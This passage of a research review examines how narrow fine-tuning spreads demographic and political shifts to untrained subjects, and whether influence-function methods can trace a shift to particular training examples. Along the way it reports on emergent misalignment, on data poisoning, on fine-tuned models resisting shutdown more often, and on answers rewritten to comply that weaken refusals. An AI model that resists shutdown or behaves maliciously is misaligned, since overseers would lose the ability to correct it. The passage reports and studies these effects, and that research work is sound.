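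Graham and colleagues also put five of the examples in the original model's prompt to test whether they would work without training. This reproduced most of the shift on economics questions but much less on other subjects, especially for the right-leaning set. Prompting a model with a few stories about female engineers would therefore be a quick way to preview how the shift spreads after fine-tuning, but it might miss much of the spread.

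The effect was weaker in Gemma 3 12B, where the shifts were 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary training data also weakened it. The left-trained GPT-4.1 kept about half its shift, while the right-trained one remained significantly shifted on only two of the ten subjects.

Some of the most striking outputs are poor evidence of a coherent political shift. The right-trained model's extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on prompts that invited hard-right views, but it also rose from 0.11 to 0.31 on prompts that invited hard-left views. A model that had simply become more right-wing should not have scored higher on the hard-left prompts, so part of the change looks like a greater willingness to go along with leading questions.

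### Insecure code and outdated bird names

The best-known case of narrow training with broad effects is *emergent misalignment*. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of such answers was 20% on eight questions the researchers had picked for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Reporting only the occupations that shifted most would exaggerate the spread in the same way.

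Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 5,400 code examples and a control model trained on secure code. Misalignment in GPT-4o rose by 13.4 percentage points on their benchmark. They then trained 12 open-weight models with two seeds each. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned than their controls with both seeds, and three others did so with only one seed. In Llama 3.1 70B, the average score fell by about 1 point out of 10 with one seed, which was not significant, and by 2 points with the other.

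The content of the examples matters. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers built datasets of 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice in any of these areas made it broadly misaligned, while correct advice in the same area did not. The pattern held across three random seeds.

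These datasets are far larger than fifty biographies, but a shift does not always need thousands of examples to spread. A later study by Betley and colleagues found that training a model on outdated names for birds made it act as if it were living in the 19th century. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to find 6,575 datasets that made Qwen3 1.7B more likely to show one of eight target behaviours, such as adopting a 19th-century persona or resisting shutdown. Each dataset had about 150 ordinary-looking requests and answers. Of those that induced the 19th-century persona, 85% also did so in all five other models the researchers tested.

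Ye and colleagues searched for datasets that had side effects, so finding many does not mean that an ordinary dataset is likely to have one. Many of the effects were modest, and some disappeared when the researchers trained on the same data again. Most datasets also changed more than one behaviour. In a sample of 64, 67% increased resistance to shutdown, apparently because fine-tuning made the model more willing to discuss the subject. A change in how the model describes people in occupations the examples never mention could likewise come from fine-tuning in general, so spread has to be measured against a model fine-tuned on neutral data.

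Reading the data gave machine-learning researchers limited help in predicting its effects. They were right in 63% of attempts to identify a behaviour that a dataset induced, compared with 50% by chance. Gadhia and colleagues similarly found that women became more common across occupations in Olmo 3 by more than the gendered words in the fine-tuning data could explain.

### Weak spread and spread in the wrong direction

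Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in untrained areas without shifting it in the direction the data suggests. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5 32B on 98 examples to name sports teams from coastal US states as its favourites, and another on 99 examples to name Southern teams. The first was expected to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' answers to nine political questions changed, but mostly in the same way, with no clear shift towards liberal or conservative views.

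Terry suggests that the models may only have learned to express opinions, or may have become less coherent. If the Southern model had been compared only with the original, some of its answers could have been mistaken for evidence of a conservative shift. The matching coastal dataset prevented that mistake, and a reversed dataset would do the same in a demographic experiment.

Fine-tuning can have side effects without visibly changing gender bias. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on legal, cybersecurity and engineering datasets of 476 to 1,131 examples. Attacks designed to draw out harmful answers then succeeded at average rates of 20.0% to 21.7%, compared with 18.8% for the original model. Results on tests of social behaviour, including gender bias, barely changed. But nothing in the study suggests that these datasets pushed towards either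 gender, so the result has little bearing on a coordinated dataset.

The direction of an effect can even depend on which version of a model is fine-tuned. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), the same insecure-code training made some intermediate versions of a model more misaligned and others slightly safer. In PoisonForge, the planted words dominated many models' poems but almost never appeared in unrelated tasks, which is another reason not to assume that a shift will spread broadly.

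### What carries a change from one subject to another?

One explanation is that fine-tuning has more effect on prompts that resemble the training examples. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, recorded the original model's internal activity on 822 test prompts and measured how far each prompt lay from the average training prompt. After harmful fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged -0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. That figure is based on averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the harmfulness of the answer to any single prompt is harder to predict.

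Format also affected the result. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. This fits the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, in which training nearly balanced short answers about gender but left stories almost unchanged. The company's fifty biographies might therefore change a story about an engineer less than a biography of a software developer.

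A second explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a general-purpose feature that the model already has. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million features. One of them, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, became more active after harmful fine-tuning. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Unlike a correlation with distance, this is causal evidence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also reports interventions on persona directions extracted before any fine-tuning, with random directions as controls.

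Different datasets do not all produce the same direction, though. In Olmo 3.1 32B, Li and colleagues found that the directions produced by bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 is identical), but the medical and insecure-code directions were unrelated (-0.04). Removing the medical direction from the model trained on medical advice cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised them to 15.3%.

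The third explanation is that the model infers what sort of person would write the training answers and then writes as that person on every subject. The food-safety datasets in the study by Graham and colleagues support this. One set of 100 answers was plain and scientifically accurate, and another had the same content in the voice of a wellness magazine. On health questions, the plain set made the model slightly less credulous (-0.05 on a scale of length 1) and the wellness set made it much more credulous (+0.48). The facts were the same, so the voice must have made the difference. However, the wellness set also moved scores on the control questions by 0.27, which suggests that the scores partly reflect a change of tone.

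Another of their results is hard to explain by the model inferring an author. Models trained on right-leaning economics chose the right-hand, clockwise or starboard option in 54% to 55% of questions about physical directions, compared with 47% for the original model and 39% to 42% for models trained on left-leaning economics. A free-market economist would have no reason to prefer those directions, so a loose association between the political and physical meanings of "right" is a more natural explanation.

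Li and colleagues argue against the persona explanation because harmful fine-tuning and an instruction to act evil produced different patterns. Fine-tuned models behaved worst on prompts close to the training data, while bad behavior under the instruction had almost no correlation with distance from that data on average. But that average combines a correlation of +0.69 in Gemma 3 27B with one of -0.66 in Olmo 3.1 32B, and the correlation in the fine-tuned Olmo model was no stronger. The comparison also assumes that a persona learned in training would affect behavior in the same way as one requested in a prompt. It shows that fine-tuning does not simply give the model an evil persona on every prompt, but a partial or context-dependent persona remains possible.

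For the fifty biographies, the explanations lead to different predictions:

- If similarity governs spread, software developers should change more than plumbers.
- If training strengthens a general feature for female characters, the odds should rise in every job, including nursing.
- If the model infers an author who wants to challenge stereotypes, it should write more male nurses and perhaps more racially varied casts.

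More than one explanation could be true at once, but changing the voice of the examples would help to separate them. The same fifty women could appear in a company's diversity brochure and in plain reference entries. If the shift spread further with one version than with the other, that would suggest the model is inferring what kind of author wrote the examples.

### From gender to race

Training on gender can affect how a model treats other groups, although the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) turned 3,847 questions about gender into 7,694 preference pairs and used DPO to train three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then tested the models on questions about nine social attributes, including race, age and disability.

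Overall accuracy, averaged over ambiguous and unambiguous questions, rose for every attribute in every model, including race. But on ambiguous questions, where the correct answer is "unknown", accuracy on physical appearance fell significantly in all three models. Accuracy on sexual orientation and disability also fell on these questions in Llama 3.1 8B.

The study compares each model only with itself before training, so practice with the question format may explain much of the improvement. The share of race questions that Mistral 7B answered in a valid format rose by 7.6 percentage points after training.

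Methods other than preference training have similar side effects. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, reduced one type of bias at a time in ten models by editing the models or their prompts, and biases about other groups often got worse. The curated texts in PALMS weakened old associations but also introduced new ones. None of these studies counted the racial groups among characters a model invented.

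### Testing the carry-over

The minimum design described earlier includes prompts about occupations that the training stories never mention. If those stories are all about engineers, these prompts would show whether the shift spreads to other occupations.

| Held-out prompt | What a change would suggest |
|---|---|
| Software developer, architect, scientist | Spread to similar professional jobs |
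| Plumber, carpenter, lorry driver | Spread to male-dominated jobs with little else in common with engineering |
| Nurse, secretary | More women everywhere if the share rises, or a lesson about defying stereotypes if it falls |
| A neighbour, a passenger on a bus | A new default for people in general, not just for workers |
| An engineer, with ethnicity recorded | Spread from gender to race |

The amount of spread to a held-out job $h$ can be expressed as a ratio:

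$$\text{spread}_h = \frac{\ln(\text{OR}_h)}{\ln(\text{OR}_{\text{engineer}})}$$

Each OR compares the odds of a female character after training on the coordinated set with the odds after training on the neutral set. A ratio of 0 means no spread, 1 means the job shifted as much as engineers did, and a negative ratio means it shifted the other way. In the invented table at the start of this section, with the first row as the neutral result, software developers score 0.65 if the shift spreads to similar jobs. Nurses score 1 if women become more common everywhere and -1 if characters defy stereotypes. The ratio is unstable when engineers barely shift, so it is worth calculating only after the main effect is clear.

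This ratio may be similar across models. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how strongly an unsafe persona appears in the training subject, such as medical advice, with how strongly it appears in another, such as DIY advice. With full-model fine-tuning, the two strengths fell along roughly the same line for a given pair of subjects, on a scale much like log odds, whatever the model family, size or common training settings. If occupations follow the same pattern, testing a few models would be enough to estimate how much a shift in descriptions of engineers carries over to plumbers.

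That result also implies that adjusting the training settings cannot prevent spread without weakening the intended lesson. Schreiber and Goldstein were more hopeful because their models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before misalignment appeared. The two findings may not conflict, because writing insecure code and threatening people are different behaviours, whereas giving bad medical advice and giving bad DIY advice are the same behaviour in two subjects. Describing more female engineers and more female plumbers is closer to the advice example. Measuring all the jobs at several points during training would show whether the descriptions of engineers change first.

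Matching the stories' lengths matters here too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few well-behaved examples seemed to cure emergent misalignment almost at once, but that differences in response length largely explained the effect. The results should also list each job separately, because *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that models with similar overall misalignment can differ greatly in which behaviours changed.

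Names carry ethnic associations, so if many of the fifty engineers are called Maria Garcia or Priya Sharma, the dataset could shift the race of the people the model describes as well as their gender. Giving the female and male versions of each story the same surname, and first names from the same ethnic background, would keep the racial mix constant. A second dataset of stories about Black engineers, half of them women, could test whether shifting race also changes gender.

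A cheaper first experiment would use the 50 workplace answers from Graham and colleagues, who have released their training data. The answers include advice about women leaving a company and about employees' pronouns, and fine-tuning on them moved GPT-4.1's opinions almost as far left as fine-tuning on 200 economics answers did. Fine-tuning an open-weight model on the workplace answers and then asking it for stories about engineers would test whether changing a model's opinions also changes the people it invents.

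## Can the responsible training examples be traced?

Suppose a company fine-tunes a chat model on 1,050 examples from several contributors, and the model then describes far more engineers as women than before. To test whether one example contributed, the company could remove it, retrain the model and measure the share of women again. Checking every example once would take 1,050 training runs, and separating each example's effect from the variation between random seeds would take many more.

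*Influence functions* use a single trained model to estimate the effect of removing each training example. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. Each example gets an *influence score*, an estimate of how much it changed a chosen output of the model.

No published study appears to have used influence scores to trace a change in the gender or race of the people in a model's stories. The closest tests concern biased word associations, opinions about a politician, invented facts, grammar and refusals.

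### The formula

The chosen output has to change smoothly with the model's weights, which rules out a count of women in sampled stories. A convenient alternative is the log-odds of "she" against "he" after a fragment $q$ such as "The engineer said that":

$$f(\theta) = \ln \frac{p_\theta(\text{she} \mid q)}{p_\theta(\text{he} \mid q)}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The log-odds are 0 when the two words are equally probable and about 0.41 when "she" is 1.5 times as probable as "he". Averaging over many fragments makes the result depend less on any one phrase, although pronoun probabilities are still an imperfect guide to whole stories.

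Comparing the two words is better than using the probability of "she" alone. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) traced how models learn to choose between sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". To find the relevant training examples, they had to subtract the scores for the incorrect sentence from the scores for the correct one. The log-odds already include that subtraction.

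The influence score of a training example $z$ is

$$I(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta)$$

The terms are easiest to read from right to left:

- $L(z,\theta)$ is the loss on the example, which is low when the model finds the example's answer probable. Its gradient, $\nabla L$, is a list with one number per weight, showing how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Training moves the weights the opposite way, which is why the formula has a minus sign.
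- $H$, the *Hessian*, is the curvature of the average loss over all the training data. In a sharply curved direction, the other examples hold the weights in place, so one example can barely move them. Multiplying by the inverse of $H$ shrinks the movement in such directions and enlarges it in flat ones.
- $\nabla f$ shows how the log-odds respond to each weight. The score is high if training on the example moves the weights in directions that favour "she".

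Removing one of $N$ examples amounts to reducing its weight in the average loss by $1/N$, as Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*. The predicted contribution of one example is therefore $I(z)/N$, and the simplest prediction for a group is the sum of its members' contributions.

Suppose that 50 of the company's 1,050 examples came from one contributor and have an average score of 20. Their predicted contribution to the log-odds is

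$$\frac{50 \times 20}{1{,}050} \approx 0.95$$

If the model would have chosen "she" over "he" 60% of the time without these examples, the odds would have been 1.5 and the log-odds 0.41. Adding 0.95 gives log-odds of 1.36, or odds of about 3.9, so the model chooses "she" about 80% of the time. In practice, the company starts with the 80% model and uses the scores to predict that removing the 50 examples would lower the rate to 60%.

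### Why a group's scores may not add up

Adding the scores assumes that each example has the same effect no matter how many of the others are missing. This assumption can fail badly, as it does in the earlier frequency model, in which a language model describes engineers as women exactly as often as its training texts do.

With 10 clean texts about engineers, 3 of them about women, and 100 coordinated texts, all about women, the share of women was 103 out of 110, or 94%. The influence formula gives each text about a woman a contribution of 1/103 to the log-odds, so the 100 coordinated texts together contribute 0.97. The formula therefore predicts that removing them would lower the share from 94% to 85%. The share would actually drop to 30%, because only the 10 clean texts would remain.

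Each text seems unimportant because 102 others have the same effect. Each removal has a larger effect as fewer of them remain, and the formula does not account for this. With 1,000 clean texts, 300 of them about women, the prediction is much better, at 31% after removal compared with a true share of 30%. Adding up scores therefore works well when the coordinated set is a small part of the relevant data and badly when it makes up most of that data, which is when it would cause the largest shift.

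The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but large models seldom reach one. The usual remedy is to add a small constant, called a damping term, to the curvature. Sindlinger and colleagues cite evidence that with this term, the scores no longer estimate the effect of removing an example and retraining.

### TracIn, TRAK and EK-FAC

A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with 49 billion billion entries, which is far too large to store or invert. Practical methods therefore ignore the Hessian or simplify it.

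*TracIn* ignores it. The method compares gradients at several checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, and adds up the results:

$$\text{TracIn}(z) = -\sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla f(\theta_t)^\top \nabla L(z, \theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ are the weights at checkpoint $t$ and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. An example scores highly if small training steps on it would have raised the log-odds. LESS, a variant for language models, uses LoRA checkpoints and corrects for gradient length. Simpler gradient-similarity methods compare gradients only at the end of training.

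*TRAK* uses random projection to compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers. This makes the matrix that stands in for the Hessian small enough to invert. TRAK repeats this for several models trained on random subsets of the data and averages the results.

*EK-FAC* keeps the full gradients and simplifies the curvature. It ignores interactions between layers and approximates the curvature of each layer $l$ with two much smaller matrices:

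$$H_l \approx A_l \otimes S_l$$

$A_l$ describes the layer's inputs, $S_l$ describes the gradients at its outputs, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. A final correction adjusts how strongly the result curves in each direction. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the exact curvature matrix has about 281 trillion entries, while EK-FAC stores about 50 million numbers, three times the number of weights in the layer. This reduction in storage allowed Grosse and colleagues to apply influence functions to large language models in 2023.

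Bao and colleagues compared the methods on a tiny language model with about 1.6 million weights. They used each method to rank 500 training passages for each of ten test passages, with a slow iterative calculation of the same formula as the reference.

| Method | Rank correlation with the reference | Set-up time | Time per test passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | – | None | 914 seconds |
| EK-FAC | 0.61 | 1.2 hours | 3.6 seconds |
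| Gradient similarity | 0.22 | None | 5.8 seconds |
| TRAK | 0.01 | 18.6 hours | 0.05 seconds |

EK-FAC clearly follows the formula most closely, but the reference did not involve retraining, so we can't tell from the table whether the formula itself predicts the effect of removing data. The comparison also puts TRAK at a disadvantage because TRAK defines the model's output differently.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, checked predictions against retraining. They left one example out of a single training step, continued training as before, and measured the change. TracIn and related methods assume that training uses plain gradient descent, but most language models train with AdamW, which adjusts each update using a running record of earlier gradients. Deng and colleagues corrected a more elaborate method related to TracIn to account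 for AdamW. The table shows the rank correlation between its predictions and the measured effects for Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on an ordinary instruction dataset.

| Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Corrected for AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 0.000002 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correction helps at every learning rate, but the scores are reasonably accurate only at the lowest one. This limits their usefulness for tracing a demographic shift, because a small dataset is least likely to cause one at a very low learning rate.

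### From word associations to an "evil" persona

The best-known use of influence functions on gender bias is in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2018), which predates modern chat models. It studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. A standard test of bias measures whether science words are closer to male words, such as "he" and "brother", and art words closer to female ones.

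Brunet and colleagues estimated how much each document in a collection contributed to this bias. They treated most of the embedding's parameters as fixed, which let them calculate the effect on each word separately and made it practical to score every document. They tested the method on Wikipedia articles and, separately, on New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007, and found that it very accurately predicted how removing documents would change the measured bias.

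This is encouraging because it shows that influence scores can predict how a gender association depends on particular texts. But word embeddings are far simpler than chat models. They depend only on counts of how often words appear near each other in the text, so a document's contribution is easy to subtract.

A shift that appears after fine-tuning may draw on associations from pretraining, but ordinary influence functions handle only one stage of training. Bao and colleagues' multi-stage method uses the curvature at both stages and assumes that fine-tuning leaves the weights close to where they started. In the two pairs of models they examined, the distance between the original and fine-tuned weights was at most 8% of the size of the original weights.

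In their main example, Dolly, a model with 3 billion parameters, wrongly answered that fortune cookies came from China. The Wikipedia article with the highest influence score states that they are not a tradition in China and describes a similar cookie from 19th-century Kyoto. The article is relevant, but it contradicts the answer. A highly ranked text about female engineers could likewise be on the right subject without having caused the shift.

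Tracing a single answer can also favour texts that merely share its wording. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) instead trace a direction in the model's internal activity, such as one associated with an "evil" persona. They fine-tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on datasets in which half the examples were harmful or wrong, including bad medical advice and insecure code. They then scored the examples and retrained the models on selected subsets.

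Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the models' evil scores, which a language model assigned by rating their answers. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could make a model more evil than training on all of them. For insecure code, the full dataset produced an evil score of about 1 out of 100, and the selected subset produced one roughly ten times as high. Concept Influence outperformed ordinary influence functions in these tests.

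A faster method measures only how strongly each example activates the chosen direction. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence, and often worked nearly as well. It did best on a real instruction dataset, where a model trained on the 5% of examples it rated safest matched the instruction-following score of a model trained on the full dataset, with an evil score of 0.8 instead of 2.3. But the method sometimes failed when the training examples had little obvious connection to the behaviour, as with mistakes in school mathematics.

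The same approach could use a direction that separates stories about women from stories about men. The version that needs less compute would probably rank every story about a woman highly, even those that changed the model little because they resembled what it already wrote. Concept Influence is more promising because it also estimates how each example moved the weights, but no one appears to have tested it on demographic bias.

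### Influence as a difference between training runs

Influence scores can depend heavily on chance. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, trained a small network twice to recognise handwritten digits, changing only the order of the first two images of a "1". One of these images received a high influence score when it came first and a much lower score when it came second, probably because the network learns most of what it needs from the first "1" it sees and less from the next. If a model were fine-tuned on 50 stories about female engineers, the scores might mostly reflect which stories it saw first.

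Panda and colleagues therefore define influence by comparing repeated training runs that include a subset of the data with repeated runs that leave it out, recording the same output each time. The subset is influential if a person who saw only the output could tell which kind of run had produced it.

That person can make two errors. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of deciding that the subset was absent when it was present, and $\beta$ the probability of deciding that it was present when it was absent. The influence is

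$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If the outputs of both kinds of run follow bell curves of the same width, the size of $\mu$ is simply the distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations. Panda and colleagues argue that this is a good approximation because training consists of many small steps, whose random effects add up to something close to a bell curve.

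Suppose a coordinated set raises the share of women from 60% to 65%, and the share varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. Then $\mu$ has a size of 1. With $\alpha$ at 5%, a person looking at a model trained without the set would have only a 26% chance of recognising that the set was absent. If the set raised the share by 15 points, $\mu$ would have a size of 3 and the chance would be 91%.

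Measuring $\mu$ directly could take hundreds of training runs, so the f-INE algorithm estimates it from one. At each of 100 checkpoints, it compares the gradient for a test question with the gradients for two batches of training examples, one that includes the subset and one that doesn't. The two sets of 100 similarities stand in for results from training runs with and without the subset. Checkpoints from one run are not independent, although subtracting the same measurements taken on a second model reduces this problem. So f-INE doesn't replace repeated training, but it uses more information than methods that average over checkpoints.

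Panda and colleagues tested it on a language model by adding 50 biased examples about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion to LIMA, a small instruction dataset, and fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on the combined data. Negative answers rose by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion compared with a model trained on clean data, though the test had only ten two-choice questions per topic.

They then ranked all the training examples by influence. Averaged over three training runs, the top 20% contained more than 60% of the biased Biden examples with f-INE and 44% with LESS, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The relative spread of scores between runs was also 64% smaller with f-INE than with LESS.

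One example that f-INE caught was a short story in which Biden remembers his childhood. The story is negative only in passing, with phrases about "a certain cynicism" and doubts about the unity he preaches. LESS scored it close to zero because its average similarity to the test question was unremarkable, while f-INE also took account of a few checkpoints where the similarity was very high. This result is useful because a coordinated story about a female engineer would be similarly inconspicuous, but it is only a single case.

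The overall detection rate is still too low to identify individual biased examples. In a dataset of 1,050 examples with 50 biased ones, the top 20% would be 210 examples. At a detection rate of 60%, these would include 30 of the biased examples and 180 harmless ones, and would miss the other 20 biased examples.

### Do high-scoring examples have the relevant property?

Sindlinger and colleagues tested this by training versions of GPT-2 on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical feature. They selected test sentences that a model got right only if its training data included the feature, then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained that feature.

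| What the model had to learn | Top ten with the feature, best influence method |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | Up to 86% |
| Correct word order in questions beginning with "which" | Up to 51% |
| Where words such as "anymore" can appear | Up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | Up to 30% |
| Facts, such as a country's capital | Up to 35% |

The row most relevant to gender has the lowest percentage, but the other 70% of the sentences were not necessarily errors, because "The boy hurt his knee" can also help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". A story about a female scientist might similarly make the model describe engineers as female more often, in which case it should get a high score. But the sentences containing words such as "himself" did not always score higher on average than the rest of the training data, even with K-FAC, which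 is closely related to EK-FAC and was the best method on grammar. The study used one seed and small models, so the percentages may not apply to a current chat model.

A simple text search did much better on this task. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. All ten of its top results contained the relevant feature. The task suits BM25 because the correct and incorrect sentences differ only in the words "himself" and "herself". BM25 matched the best influence method on questions with "which" and did worse on everything else in the table.

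Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested cases where many examples teach the same thing, as in a coordinated set. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5 4B on invented facts, such as the single value that a made-up function always returns. Each fact appeared in 1 to 50 differently worded documents, and the model could have learned it only from those documents.

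With one document per fact, TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time and EK-FAC 70%. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK's top 50 results contained fewer than 10% of the right documents, and EK-FAC's contained 45%. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the test question reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. BM25 did well throughout because the invented names were easy to search for.

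Yu and colleagues found two causes that they could partly fix. The evidence in a document usually sits in a few tokens, and averaging over the whole document dilutes it. The standard loss also gives little weight to tokens that the trained model already predicts with confidence:

$$\nabla L_{\text{standard}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. If a fine-tuned model gives "she" a probability of 99% at some point in a training story, the standard gradient there is only 1% as large as one based on log-odds. The pronoun may have changed the model a lot early in training, when the model gave "she" a lower probability, but it adds very little to a score calculated at the end.

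Using log-odds for the training documents and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. Log-odds also helped on a separate set of real facts, where Yu and colleagues deleted the top-ranked documents and retrained the model with eight seeds. When TRAK chose the documents, accuracy at the largest number of deletions fell by 40% with log-odds and 8% without. When EK-FAC chose them, accuracy fell by 46% with both changes instead of 30%. For stories about engineers, the equivalent would be to score the names and pronouns instead of averaging over several hundred words of plot.

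If the suspected examples are about engineers, a company could start with a text search, finding every story that mentions an engineer and counting the women. Search is much less useful when the responsible examples look unrelated to the effect. For instance, answers about workplace diversity could make a model describe engineers as women more often, even if none of the answers mentions an engineer. Influence methods are worth using mainly in such cases, although Yu and colleagues and Sindlinger and colleagues tested them on more direct connections.

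### Does changing the high-scoring examples change the model?

Deleting documents worked in the tests on facts, but it has worked poorly for broader behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples that most affected whether a model declined to answer unanswerable questions. The study changed 2.5% of the data and retrained four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. Rewriting the answers while keeping the questions had strong effects in the intended direction.

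They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B. The table shows scores on two safety benchmarks, where higher is better. "Highest-scoring" means the examples that EK-FAC rated as contributing most to refusals.

| Change to the training data | Examples changed | WJB-Harmful | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.792 | 0.841 |
| Deleted | Highest-scoring | 0.784 | 0.825 |
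| Deleted | Random | 0.763 | 0.806 |
| Given double weight | Highest-scoring | 0.779 | 0.816 |
| Answers rewritten to refuse | Highest-scoring | 0.880 | 0.859 |
| Answers rewritten to refuse | Random | 0.795 | 0.844 |
| Answers rewritten to comply | Highest-scoring | 0.334 | 0.416 |
| Answers rewritten to comply | Random | 0.346 | 0.631 |

Deleting the examples that supposedly contributed most to refusals reduced safety less than deleting random examples did. Doubling their weight should have made the model safer, but both scores fell slightly. The table doesn't report the spread between training runs, so differences this small could be noise, but the results don't show the predicted pattern.

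One reason may be that many examples teach a model to refuse, so enough remain after a few are removed, whereas a particular fact may depend on a handful of documents. A coordinated set could resemble either case. If it contains almost all the stories about engineers in the fine-tuning data, deleting it should reverse most of the shift. But if ordinary post-training data also leads the model to describe engineers as female more often, as Olmo 3's seems to, deleting the top-scoring examples may change little.

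The strong effect of rewriting doesn't prove that the original examples were responsible. Rewriting teaches the model something new, much as data poisoning does, and even random examples had a large effect when their answers were rewritten to comply. The comparison with random examples shows that, at least on HarmBench, the scores can identify examples where a new answer has an unusually large effect, but it doesn't show what the original answers had taught the model.

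Partial deletion can also mislead. When Pan and colleagues removed a third of their mislabelled physician biographies, along with some correct ones, Llama's gender gap grew. Taken at face value, that result would imply that the mislabelled biographies weren't responsible for the gap.

### Do the methods agree?

If several methods ranked the same examples highest, that would be some reassurance that those examples were responsible. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven models and five fine-tuning datasets. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal activity, text embeddings from a separate model, and shared words.

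Methods from different families agreed little, and the rank correlation between gradient methods and text embeddings was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two examples another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods in the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between shared words and text embeddings.

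They conclude that methods with low overall correlation can still agree on the relative importance of individual examples. Their prediction test does not quite support this, because it also counts a perfectly reversed ranking as predictable. An accuracy of 75% corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.5 or -0.5. Simple gradient methods and a version with curvature predicted each other well, yet their average rank correlation was negligible. The methods most likely ranked the examples similarly for some test items and in roughly the opposite order for others. A reversed ranking would point a company looking for the cause of a shift to the wrong examples.

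Kowal and colleagues found only moderate agreement even between ordinary influence functions and Concept Influence, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.45 on three of their four datasets. The methods measure different things, so their disagreement doesn't show that every method is wrong. But Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. Investigators would limit this risk by choosing the method, the test prompts and the number of examples to flag before seeing who wrote the examples.

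### What can a score prove about who caused a shift?

A high score is a reason to investigate an example, but only retraining can confirm that it mattered. The company would remove all of one contributor's examples, train several models with different seeds, and compare them with models trained without an equal number of randomly chosen examples. As a further test, it could train models on the contributor's stories with the characters' genders swapped. If the share of women fell clearly in both experiments, the company would have good evidence that these stories had raised it.

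Influence scores for training texts don't establish who was responsible in the ordinary sense. Linking a text to a person requires records of who submitted it, and that person may have written about female engineers only because the instructions asked for them. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken scores could lead to unwarranted blame. A low score doesn't prove a contributor innocent either, because it can result from the text's position in the training order or from other texts that teach the same thing.

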